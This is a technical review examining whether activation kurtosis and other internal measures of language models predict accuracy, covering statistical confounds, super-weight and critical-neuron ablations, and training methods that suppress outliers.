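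Chen and colleagues' main finding seems to conflict with that of Cao and colleagues, who saw no significant difference in MUI between questions a model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. But Cao and colleagues compared different questions, which vary in difficulty and subject, while Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question. MUI also sets a fixed limit on how many neurons can count as active over a whole answer, and Chen and colleagues found that the difference between correct and incorrect answers became clearer when they removed such a limit.

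### How both results can hold

Osman and colleagues found almost no relation between activations and performance, while Chen and colleagues found a usable one, but the two studies measured different things at different times. Osman and colleagues recorded hidden states while the model read a prompt and related them to how much an example helped on average over hundreds of questions. Chen and colleagues recorded neuron activations while the model wrote an answer and related them to whether that answer was correct. Signs that a model is going wrong may appear only once it starts working through the problem.

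The statistics also capture different information. Kurtosis on a single token depends on how unequal the activations are, but not on which neurons have the large ones. Suppose two 32-token answers each have 500 strongly active neurons per token. If the first answer uses the same 500 throughout and the second uses 500 new ones for each token, the second uses 16,000 different neurons in total, but token kurtosis can be identical in both. If wrong answers differ from right ones mainly in how often the model switches between groups of neurons, as Chen and colleagues suggest, kurtosis could be the same for both.

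Neither study tested whether the kurtosis of feed-forward neurons differs between right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' design would suit such a test. For each question that a model answers correctly only some of the time, one could calculate the average token kurtosis of the gated hidden activation over the first 32 tokens of each answer, excluding special tokens. One could then report how often a correct answer has higher kurtosis than an incorrect answer to the same question. Repeating the comparison with output entropy would show whether recording the neurons was worth the effort.

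## Ruling out size, family and chance

Suppose a researcher measures late-layer kurtosis in eight models and finds a correlation of 0.7 with benchmark accuracy. The correlation could be due to chance in a small sample, model size, a search through many measures, or counting closely related models as separate ones. Shared trends over time, the main problem within a training run, don't arise here.

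### Sample size

The Fisher transformation converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.7, z is 0.867, and with eight models the standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to r gives a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly perfect. With 30 models the interval would be 0.45 to 0.85, and with 100 it would be 0.58 to 0.79.

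The formula assumes that the models are independent and that both quantities are roughly normally distributed. Kurtosis can differ by a factor of a hundred between models, so taking its logarithm first or using ranks is safer.

In a small sample, a few uncertain entries can also determine whether a correlation is significant. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a correlation of 0.56 between parameter count and human-graded scores over 17 models (p = 0.019). Three of those models are proprietary, so their sizes were estimates. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was significant. Size may still matter, because with only 14 models, a Pearson correlation below about 0.53 would not reach significance.

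### Model size

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. If x is the activation measure, y is accuracy and s is the logarithm of the parameter count, then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xs · r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

Suppose the measure has a correlation of 0.80 with log size, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with log size. Then

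partial r = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.85) / √(0.36 × 0.2775) = 0.02 / 0.316 ≈ 0.06

Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.68 between the measure and accuracy, close to the original 0.70. Controlling for size leaves a partial correlation of only 0.06, but this result is sensitive to small changes in the original correlation. An original correlation of 0.80 would give a partial correlation of 0.38, and one of 0.60 would give −0.25. With eight models, the 95 percent interval around 0.06 runs from −0.72 to 0.78, so the calculation doesn't rule out a relation between the measure and accuracy that is independent of size.

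*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* controlled for size across its eight models. Its measure of uncertainty about the next token had a correlation of −0.85 with log parameter count and a Spearman correlation of −0.80 (p = 0.017) with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. Controlling for size reduced the TruthfulQA correlation to −0.29 (p = 0.48) and weakened the correlation between effective rank and performance on a bracket-completion task from −0.69 to −0.55. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate either result from a general effect of scale.

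Two of their correlations survived the control. On a task of continuing sequences such as DYDYDY, models with a lower participation ratio or effective rank did better, with partial correlations of −0.90 (p = 0.003) and −0.82 (p = 0.013). But the researchers designed that task themselves to test for compact representations, so the result is weaker evidence than one from an established benchmark would be.

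Many internal measures follow size this closely. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), the variation in distances between a model's representations of different emotions had a Spearman correlation of −0.89 with parameter count across 12 models. Size doesn't explain every correlation. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a partial correlation of 0.75 between the effective dimension of a network's output and its classification accuracy, controlling for capacity. For language models that generate text, however, its main evidence is a correlation between two geometric measures, not between either measure and accuracy.

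Controlling for size can also remove a real effect. If larger models perform better because their neurons are more selective, selectivity will add little to a prediction that already uses size, even though it partly explains why size helps. A partial correlation near zero therefore suggests that the measure is redundant for prediction, but it doesn't show that heavy tails play no role in how large models work.

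### Searching over measures and layers

A researcher who calculates 3 measures at each of 32 layers and compares them with 5 benchmarks runs 3 × 32 × 5 = 480 tests. About 24 would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. If the tests were independent and there were eight models, the strongest correlation produced by chance alone would typically be about 0.9 in magnitude, so a correlation of 0.7 at the best layer would be unremarkable.

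The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0001 here. With eight models, only a correlation above 0.96 would pass. That is too strict, because neighboring layers have similar activations and benchmarks rank models in similar ways, which makes many of the tests redundant.

A permutation test accounts for this overlap. The researcher randomly reassigns the benchmark scores among the models, keeping each model's five scores together, then recalculates all 480 correlations and records the strongest. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose strongest correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Shuffling treats the models as interchangeable, so if their sizes vary, the researcher should swap scores only between models of similar size.

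A researcher can search many layers for a statistic that predicts performance. Kaliaperumal measured a kurtosis of 14 in the first layer of BERT-base and 271 in the eleventh. The amount of text can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *Latent Performance Profiling*, the ranking of models by participation ratio from 10 prompts correlated at only 0.05 with the ranking from 1,000 prompts, while 100 prompts gave nearly the same ranking as 1,000. The paper also doesn't adjust its p-values for multiple tests. It compares three measures with three benchmarks and two new tasks, which makes 15 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The two p-values for the symbol task are 0.003, which would narrowly pass, and 0.013, which would fail.

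### Related models

Fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their weights, so they are not independent observations. Suppose a sample of 40 models consists of ten fine-tunes of each of four base models, and fine-tuning barely changes either kurtosis or accuracy. A correlation of 0.7 would have a p-value below 0.00001 if all 40 models were independent, but the sample effectively contains only four independent observations, which gives a p-value of 0.30.

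Differences between families can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one family has kurtosis values of 100, 110 and 120 with accuracies of 50, 48 and 46 percent, and another has kurtosis values of 500, 510 and 520 with accuracies of 70, 68 and 66 percent. The correlation is −1 within each family but 0.98 over all six models, because the second family has both higher kurtosis and higher accuracy.

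Architecture can create differences of this kind. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports per-channel kurtosis below 10 in models with linear attention, which requires less compute than standard softmax attention, and peaks above 30 in Qwen2.5, which uses softmax. Mixing the two designs in one sample is as risky as mixing gated and plain feed-forward layers.

A researcher can control for family by subtracting each family's average from both the activation statistic and the benchmark score, then correlating what remains. Size still varies within a family, so this check must also control for size. A stricter test is to fit the predictor on some families and predict the scores of another. *PhyloLM* (2024) did this with a distance based on how similar two models' outputs are. Its predictions for left-out families explained about 48 percent of the variance in benchmark scores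 and also correlated with the true scores within families.

### How DV-Lens handles these problems

The DV-Lens study by Cui and colleagues uses several of these checks, although it measures weights rather than activations. For each column w of a weight matrix, it calculates

readout = U J w

J estimates the average effect, over many prompts, of a small change in the output of that column's layer on the model's final vector. U is the vocabulary matrix. For each token, the readout contains the change in the token's score if the column's activation increases by one.

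As with vocabulary kurtosis, a few unusually long token vectors in U can give a readout heavy tails. Cui and colleagues therefore compared their readouts with those of random Gaussian directions of the same dimension and length, passed through the same matrices. Over 21 models, the real readouts had higher excess kurtosis, by 2.36 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 1.91 to 2.87. The difference was positive in every model and largest in the feed-forward matrices, at 5.44. When they left out each of 13 model families in turn, the average difference stayed between 2.20 and 2.47.

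The comparison shows that the weights have structure that random directions lack, but the size of the difference predicts ability poorly. The difference is 1.49 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2.68 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.53 in Qwen2.5-14B. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest value, 0.63.

DV-Complexity, the other measure in the study, is the share of the weights lost by replacing each column with its group's average. Its correlation with benchmark scores was 0.904, but shuffling the group labels reduced this to 0.216. Shuffling preserves the advantage that wider matrices get from the fixed number of groups, so that advantage can't account for most of the correlation.

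Size could still contribute in other ways. Grouping algorithms fit vectors with few coordinates more closely than vectors with many, which would also give wider models higher scores. Grouping the columns by their weights alone, without readouts, already gave a correlation of 0.800. The 95 percent interval for the improvement over that baseline runs from −0.02 to 0.31. The 48 models range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and none of the controls holds parameter count constant.

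The family check is also limited. Leaving out one of 17 families leaves about 45 of the 48 models on average, so the correlation is unlikely to change much. The check would reveal a result that depended on one unusual family, but it doesn't test predictions for a new family. The 21-model comparison also counts Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a set of DeepSeek models built on Qwen as four separate families, so when one is left out, related models stay in the sample.

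Cui and colleagues also trained six models on benchmark answers. The models' benchmark ranks rose, while their DV-Complexity ranks hardly moved. This suggests that leaked questions don't distort the measure much. But fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the measure might also miss a real improvement.

### Representation dispersion

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, links widely spread hidden vectors to low perplexity. The main experiment compares texts within each model, although the abstract describes a difference between models. The researchers took 100,000 passages of 512 tokens, sorted them into bins by perplexity and measured the average distance between the last-layer vectors in each bin. Bins with lower perplexity had more widely spread vectors in Llama, Phi, Mistral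 and Qwen models.

The experiment therefore shows only which texts a model predicts well. It doesn't contradict Dettmers and colleagues, who compared models and found that better ones had more outliers. The relation is probably looser for single passages, since averaging within bins removes most of the variation between passages.

To rank models, the researchers calculated a different quantity from the vocabulary matrix, without running any text. For mathematics, it is the average distance between digit tokens plus the average distance between digits and everyday words. This sum ranked nine Qwen checkpoints in the exact order of their accuracy on the MATH benchmark. But the checkpoints differ in size as well as training, and accuracy rose with size, so this result doesn't show that the measure predicts anything beyond what parameter count already does. The researchers recommend it only as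 a coarse filter for comparing models within one family.

### Weight spectra

Wilson and colleagues use only the weights of a network's final layer. With the setting they chose for comparing finished image models, their measure reduces to

score = ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues) + constant

The eigenvalues are those of WᵀW, where W is the final weight matrix. The score is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. A negative correlation with accuracy therefore means that better models tend to have more even spectra, contrary to the paper's title, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*.

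The Spearman correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for image models, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant, so neither language-model result is significant. Parameter count would probably rank the Pythia models better, because accuracy usually rises steadily with size in such a family.

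The result for image models leaves out two groups in which the measure failed. The table shows how strongly the measure and an older one, the squared size of the weights, correlate (Spearman) with accuracy on the ImageNet test.

| Image models | Wilson and colleagues' measure | Squared size of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Older weights for ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.88 |
| Current weights, most architectures | −0.71 | 0.54 |
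| Models with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Dropout randomly switches off units during training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this keeps complex correlations from forming in the final weights, which is plausible. But excluding a group of models after the measure has failed on them makes the remaining correlation look stronger than it would be on a new collection.

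The older measure gives a clearer reason for caution. For ResNets alone, its correlation with accuracy was −1.00 with the older weights, a perfect ranking. With the current weights, which come from improved training methods, the correlation was 0.50, so the measure had become misleading. Feed-forward kurtosis could fail in the same way if developers change how they train models.

### What an activation measure adds

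Perplexity is the most obvious competitor. To compare models with different tokenizers, a researcher can divide the total loss on a text by its length in bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = −Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

An activation measure is useful for predicting accuracy only if it improves on a prediction from bits per byte, parameter count and the amount of training data. In the example above, log size alone explains 72.25 percent of the variance in accuracy. Adding kurtosis raises that to 72.36 percent, even though kurtosis has a correlation of 0.7 with accuracy.

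Adding even a useless measure to a prediction improves its fit to the language models it was fitted on. With eight models, adding a column of random numbers to the same size-based prediction would raise the explained variance by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The comparison therefore has to use models left out of the fit.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) sets out a suitable series of tests for geometric measures. It starts with the plain Spearman correlation, then removes the effect of size and training tokens. It does this first with a linear fit and then with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and tokens. It also controls for all the training settings together. Finally, it calculates how much variance a measure explains beyond size, compute and tokens, with models split into five groups for validation. For public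 models, each family should stay in one group so that fine-tunes of the same base don't appear on both sides of the split.

*Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2025) tested eight measures of hidden states as indicators of text quality. Some mostly reflected text length and lost their apparent predictive power once length was controlled, which shows why simple baselines matter. Together, the measures still added information to ordinary text statistics, raising a classifier's accuracy in identifying which of six models wrote a text from 69 to 78 percent.

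No study appears to have run such a test for kurtosis or outlier concentration in feed-forward neurons. There is some reason to expect a small gain at best, since models with the same perplexity can have very different tails in their activation distributions. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), several versions of a 160-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of about 41. The standard version had an outlier with an excess kurtosis of 81, but a change to the attention layers suppressed it.

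Activation measures do better at predicting how well a model tolerates rounding. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations in Llama-3.2-3B to four bits and measured the error as a share of the total squared activation.

| Activations rounded | Excess kurtosis | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Input to W_gate and W_up | 4 | 10.0% |
| Input to the attention output matrix | 21 | 14.5% |
| Input to the query, key and value matrices | 24 | 21.5% |
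| Input to W_down | 222 | 37.8% |

The error rises with kurtosis at every step. This difference can't be seen in full-precision perplexity, which is a single number for the whole model, measured before any rounding.

### A correlation that faded on corrupted images

A correlation can also depend on the test set. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned three image classifiers of different depths and measured their class separability, the share of variance in their activations that lies between image classes. The predictor was the number of times during training that class separability jumped by more than 5 percent of its starting value.

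On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correlation between jumps and accuracy was −0.84 over 30 runs, with a 95 percent interval from −0.91 to −0.72. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and frost to the test images, the correlation was −0.19 over 15 runs, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.32. The averages for each architecture explain most of the difference between the two correlations.

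| Architecture | Jumps, CIFAR-10 runs | Accuracy, clean images | Jumps, CIFAR-10-C runs | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 85.5% | 0.4 | 64.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 79.6% | 7.2 | 65.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.7 | 74.0% | 8.0 | 63.1% |

Both sets of runs trained on clean images, so the number of jumps hardly differs between them. The accuracies do differ, and the three architectures are up to 11 points apart on clean images but less than 3 points apart on corrupted ones.

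The correlation on clean images came mostly from differences between the architectures. Depth alone had a stronger correlation with accuracy, −0.93. The correlation between jumps and accuracy shrank to −0.31 when Jithendrakumar controlled for depth, and to 0.04 when controlling for architecture. The 30 runs therefore provided little more information than three models would have.

If kurtosis mainly reflects a model's design, it could predict accuracy only on tests where the designs happen to rank in the same order by accuracy as by kurtosis. A researcher could check this by measuring each model's kurtosis once and correlating it with accuracy on both a standard benchmark and a harder version, such as one with reworded questions.

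## Testing cause by removing or preventing outliers

Correlations can't show whether outliers make a model better, so researchers also remove or prevent them. Removing a few extreme units from a trained model can destroy its ability to write. However, models trained in a way that keeps outliers from forming perform about as well as ordinary ones. A trained model can therefore depend on its outliers even if good performance doesn't require them.

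### Removing one weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. This "super weight" is in the down projection of the third layer, where it connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. To find such weights, they run one prompt and look for a down projection with an extreme value in both its input and its output. If neuron k has a very large activation aₖ and a large weight Wⱼₖ to coordinate j, their product dominates the output there:

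outputⱼ = Σ Wⱼᵢ aᵢ ≈ Wⱼₖ aₖ

The positions of the extreme input and output then identify the weight. Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights per model.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.1 | 7.6 |
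| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

Removing the super weight shrinks the model's massive activation by 75 percent. To test whether this shrinkage causes the drop in performance, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its original value. They estimate that this recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, but the true share may be smaller. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande match the intact model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error, and without those two benchmarks the share is 31 percent. Restoring the activation recovers only about 10 percent of the loss as measured by the logarithm of perplexity. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the weight's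 effect on other tokens.

Removing the super weight changes the residual stream but not the activation of the neuron that feeds the weight. That activation is calculated before the down projection, so it stays just as extreme, and the kurtosis of the neurons in that layer stays the same. The model's collapse shows that it depends on what this one neuron adds to the stream.

Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the top prediction without the super weight is "the", at 9.0 percent. The super weight thus lowers the probability of frequent tokens, unlike the last-layer outlier dimensions that raise it in several models.

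Yu and colleagues also enlarged super weights by factors of up to three. At the best settings, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points in Llama-7B and 0.1 points in Llama-13B. Gains this small could come from trying several factors and reporting the best. If a larger outlier improved a finished model much, this test should have shown a larger gain.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the published positions. Perplexity rose from 13.1 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and it became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In five other models, removing the two largest down-projection weights made no difference. They conclude that not all language models show the effect. But they chose these weights by size, which Yu and colleagues had already shown to be a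 poor guide, so these five models may have super weights that they missed.

### Critical neurons in 21 models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small groups of units that a model can't function without. They added strong random noise 100 times to the input vectors of a 30-token text and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then set units to zero cumulatively, starting with the top-ranked, until perplexity on that text had risen at least tenfold.

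The search succeeded in all 21 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), with groups of 3 to 45 units. Most of these units are in the first and last layers and belong to the down projection. Qin and colleagues call them neurons, but they seem to count the outputs of every matrix as neurons. If so, the critical units are mostly coordinates of the down-projection output, not the hidden neurons whose kurtosis this report covers. Qin and colleagues did much less damage when they switched off the ten top-ranked units of the gate and up projections, which do correspond to hidden neurons. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

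The size of the collapse varies enormously.

| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before, WikiText-103 | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The paper's abstract attributes a perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a model with 72 billion parameters, but that figure comes from Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. Subramanian and colleagues found no effect from removing large weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this paper's result for the same model shows that it does have fragile points, which can't be identified by weight size.

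In three models with about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. Two are multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score above zero, so the models had probably stopped giving answers in a readable form. Gemma-7B's perplexity is also far worse than the roughly 256,000 it would have if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Removing the units therefore made the model confidently wrong, which losing information alone would not do.

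In the two smallest Llama models, the collapse required removing all four critical units. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three raised perplexity to at most 24.9, while removing all four raised it above 1.5 million. Switching off one unit at a time would miss such a group.

Ranking units by activation size worked much less well. In the 70-billion-parameter models, switching off up to 1,000 of the units with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly. Kurtosis depends almost entirely on the largest activations, so high kurtosis may come from units that contribute little to the model's performance.

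### Dependence without necessity

A trained model may depend on an outlier only because its other weights have adapted to it. Suppose an early layer adds 50 to one coordinate on every text, and a later layer subtracts 50 before using that coordinate. The 50 carries no information, but removing it leaves the coordinate 50 too low in every later computation that uses it. A model trained without either step would work equally well. Massive activations are nearly constant across texts, so later layers could easily adapt to them in this way.

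*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports a test that fits this explanation. The test deleted a super weight from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance without relearning the original weight, and its effect was spread over many other weights. The rest of the model was apparently still intact and could work with a substitute for the outlier.

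Weights that a model needs to perform well aren't necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, which they treat as super weights, its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 60.7 to 25.3 percent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections raised accuracy to 64.2 percent.

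### Training without outliers

Bobby He and colleagues designed a transformer block that produces far fewer outliers in the residual stream. It removes the normalization layers before the attention and feed-forward layers, scales down what each layer adds to the stream, and limits how sharply attention can focus on one token. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model with this design and a standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9, although the standard model's kurtosis was up to 10,000 times as high in some layers. At 7 billion parameters and 6 billion training tokens, the two models reached about the same loss, but average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the new one.

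In the 7-billion-parameter model, changing one setting of the AdamW optimizer also suppressed outliers, keeping kurtosis below 10, but it slowed training markedly.

*From Attention to Activation* changed both attention and the optimizer. Ordinary softmax forces each attention head to distribute a total weight of 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of it goes to the first token. The modified version lets a head attend to almost nothing:

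softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can favor particular coordinates. To address this, the new optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient with a random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. The table shows the average kurtosis of the residual stream, excluding the first token.

| Model | Kurtosis, standard | Kurtosis, modified | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, modified |
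|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60 million | 78 | 7.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million | 142 | 7.3 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-2 style, 350 million | 162 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4 billion | 352 | 3.0 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 style, 130 million | 170 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

The modified models have almost no outliers but predict text just as well. At the first token, kurtosis in the largest model fell from 1,657 to 3.1.

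These methods change several things at once, so an improvement from the new optimizer could cancel out harm from the loss of outliers. A larger experiment makes this less likely. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained six models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their method combines the Muon optimizer with two changes to the architecture. One gives each normalization layer a single scale for all coordinates, and the other adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread large values over many coordinates.

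| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Average accuracy, ten benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5% | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5% | 11.4 |
| Muon for all weights | 361 | 41.0% | 11.7 |
| Muon and one architectural change | 703 | 40.0% | 12.3 |
| Muon and the other architectural change | 67 | 41.8% | 11.2 |
| Muon and both changes | 0.04 | 41.4% | 11.2 |

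Of the models trained with the Muon optimizer, the one without architectural changes has an excess kurtosis of 1,575 and the one with both changes has 0.04, but their accuracy differs by only 0.1 points. Across all six models, the Spearman correlation between kurtosis and accuracy is 0.06.

Park and colleagues then used their method to train a model on a trillion tokens, and outliers still didn't form. When rounded to four bits, that model averaged 35.7 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 26.5 percent for a model trained with Adam. Outliers therefore harm performance when a model runs at low precision.

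*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) extends the evidence to another design and to the feed-forward activations. The aim was to train models with 8-bit numbers, a process that large outliers can disrupt. In a run of 420 billion tokens, kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama model, and training remained smooth. The paper also compares an unstable run with a successful one. In the unstable run, kurtosis became abnormal long before the loss diverged, so it may be a useful warning of numerical problems even if it can't rank finished models.

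### Kurtosis in models trained in different ways

These experiments weaken the case for using kurtosis to compare the performance of models trained with different methods. A high value may reflect the optimizer or the normalization, and a developer can change either without affecting accuracy much. The relation with performance can even reverse. *From Attention to Activation* reports a Spearman correlation between kurtosis and perplexity of −1 among four standard GPT-2 models but 0.8 among four modified ones, where better models tend to have lower kurtosis. Four models per group are too few to establish a trend, but the difference shows that a relation found under one training method may not hold under another.

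Models with similarly low kurtosis can differ in performance. In shorter runs with 130-million-parameter models, *From Attention to Activation* reports a kurtosis of 3.0 and a perplexity of 26.8 for a model trained with OrthoAdam. A model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer, had a kurtosis of 3.2 but a perplexity of 33.4, despite training eight times as long.

He and colleagues provide the most varied comparison, with 15 versions of a 125-million-parameter model trained using three architectures and five sets of training choices. Kurtosis ranged from 1.2 to 61.4, and its Spearman correlation with perplexity was only 0.23. In the standard architecture, removing dropout raised kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7 and improved perplexity from 16.00 to 15.53. Replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes, also improved perplexity, from 15.40 to 14.80, but lowered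 kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1.

Kurtosis could still be informative among models trained in the same way. These results are also limited evidence about late layers. He and colleagues found similar kurtosis in both designs at the input to the vocabulary matrix, so their block removed outliers mainly from earlier layers. Most of the measurements come from the residual stream, where kurtosis can be low even when neurons are very selective.

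### Uneven outgoing connections

One fine-tuning study seems to support the idea that concentration improves a model. In *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025) found that neurons that connect much more strongly to some coordinates of the residual stream than to others matter more to performance than neurons with uniform connections.

They then added a term to the fine-tuning loss that makes the connections less equal, by lowering their entropy. One way to write such an entropy for neuron i is

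Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = |vᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |vᵢₖ|

Here vᵢⱼ is the neuron's weight to coordinate j. The entropy is zero if the neuron affects only one coordinate and highest if it affects all of them equally. In both the PaLM-2 and Gemma-2 families, models fine-tuned with the extra term did better on mathematics, programming and language understanding than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Using entropy to choose which neurons to remove also worked considerably better than choosing at random or by magnitude.

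This result is causal because Stahlberg and Kumar changed the training and accuracy improved. But outgoing entropy, like vocabulary kurtosis, describes weights rather than activations, so it doesn't determine how a neuron's activity varies across tokens. For example, a neuron that connects to only one coordinate could be equally active on every token.

Fine-tuning with this term may also change the activations. If many neurons write to the same few coordinates, the kurtosis of the down-projection output will rise even if the neurons' own kurtosis doesn't. Recording both tensors before and after fine-tuning would show whether the accuracy gain is accompanied by heavier tails.

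### An experiment for late-layer kurtosis

A direct test would vary the kurtosis of late feed-forward neurons during training and keep everything else the same. No study appears to have done this. One way is to add a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ (ln K − ln K*)²

K is the average token kurtosis at relative depths above 0.75, excluding special tokens. K* is the target for that run, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty can raise kurtosis as well as lower it, unlike the methods that prevent outliers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured an excess kurtosis of 333 in the neurons of Qwen3-1.7B, so targets of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 would range from below to above an ordinary value for a model of that size.

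The penalty should apply to each activation multiplied by the length of its neuron's output vector, because otherwise the model could meet the target just by rescaling neurons. Rescaling doesn't change neuron kurtosis, so kurtosis can be used as a second check that the penalty has altered how selectively neurons respond.

All runs should have the same architecture, number of parameters, data and order of training examples. One control group would be trained without a penalty. A second would be trained with the penalty applied to early layers, to test whether any extra term in the loss has the same effect.

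The researcher should compare accuracy both after the same number of training tokens and between checkpoints with the same held-out loss. The first comparison measures the whole effect of changing kurtosis, and the second measures whether kurtosis affects accuracy beyond its effect on loss. The second alone could be misleading. If heavier tails improve accuracy by lowering the loss, matching the loss would hide the benefit. Checkpoints with equal loss may also have trained on different numbers of tokens, so the report should give those numbers.

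Each target needs several runs with different random seeds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, the number of runs per group is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds. If s is 0.5 points, detecting a difference of 1 point takes about four runs per group, or five or six after a correction for small samples. Detecting half a point takes about 16. The models must also be large enough to score clearly above chance on the benchmarks, and the evaluation should use at least 16-bit precision so that rounding errors don't favor the runs with low kurtosis.

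If accuracy rises steadily with the kurtosis target in late layers but not in the early-layer control, heavier tails probably improve the model. If accuracy is the same at every target, kurtosis could still be a useful indicator among ordinary models, but raising it would not help. If accuracy peaks near the kurtosis that the model reaches without a penalty, ordinary training already finds a good level, and raising or lowering kurtosis would reduce accuracy.

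### Using kurtosis as a training target

Once developers train models to reach a certain kurtosis, it may stop indicating anything about quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable when people make it a target. In ordinary training, kurtosis might rise because neurons become more selective, but under a penalty it can rise because there is an easier way to reach the target, such as rescaling a neuron or making a few neurons extreme on tokens that hardly matter.

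Training models to a target kurtosis also makes kurtosis a worse indicator of performance, because the models no longer vary much in it. If every developer aimed for 100, good and bad models would have nearly the same value. A later correlation study should therefore not pool runs from the proposed experiment with ordinary models, since the researcher chose the runs' kurtosis.
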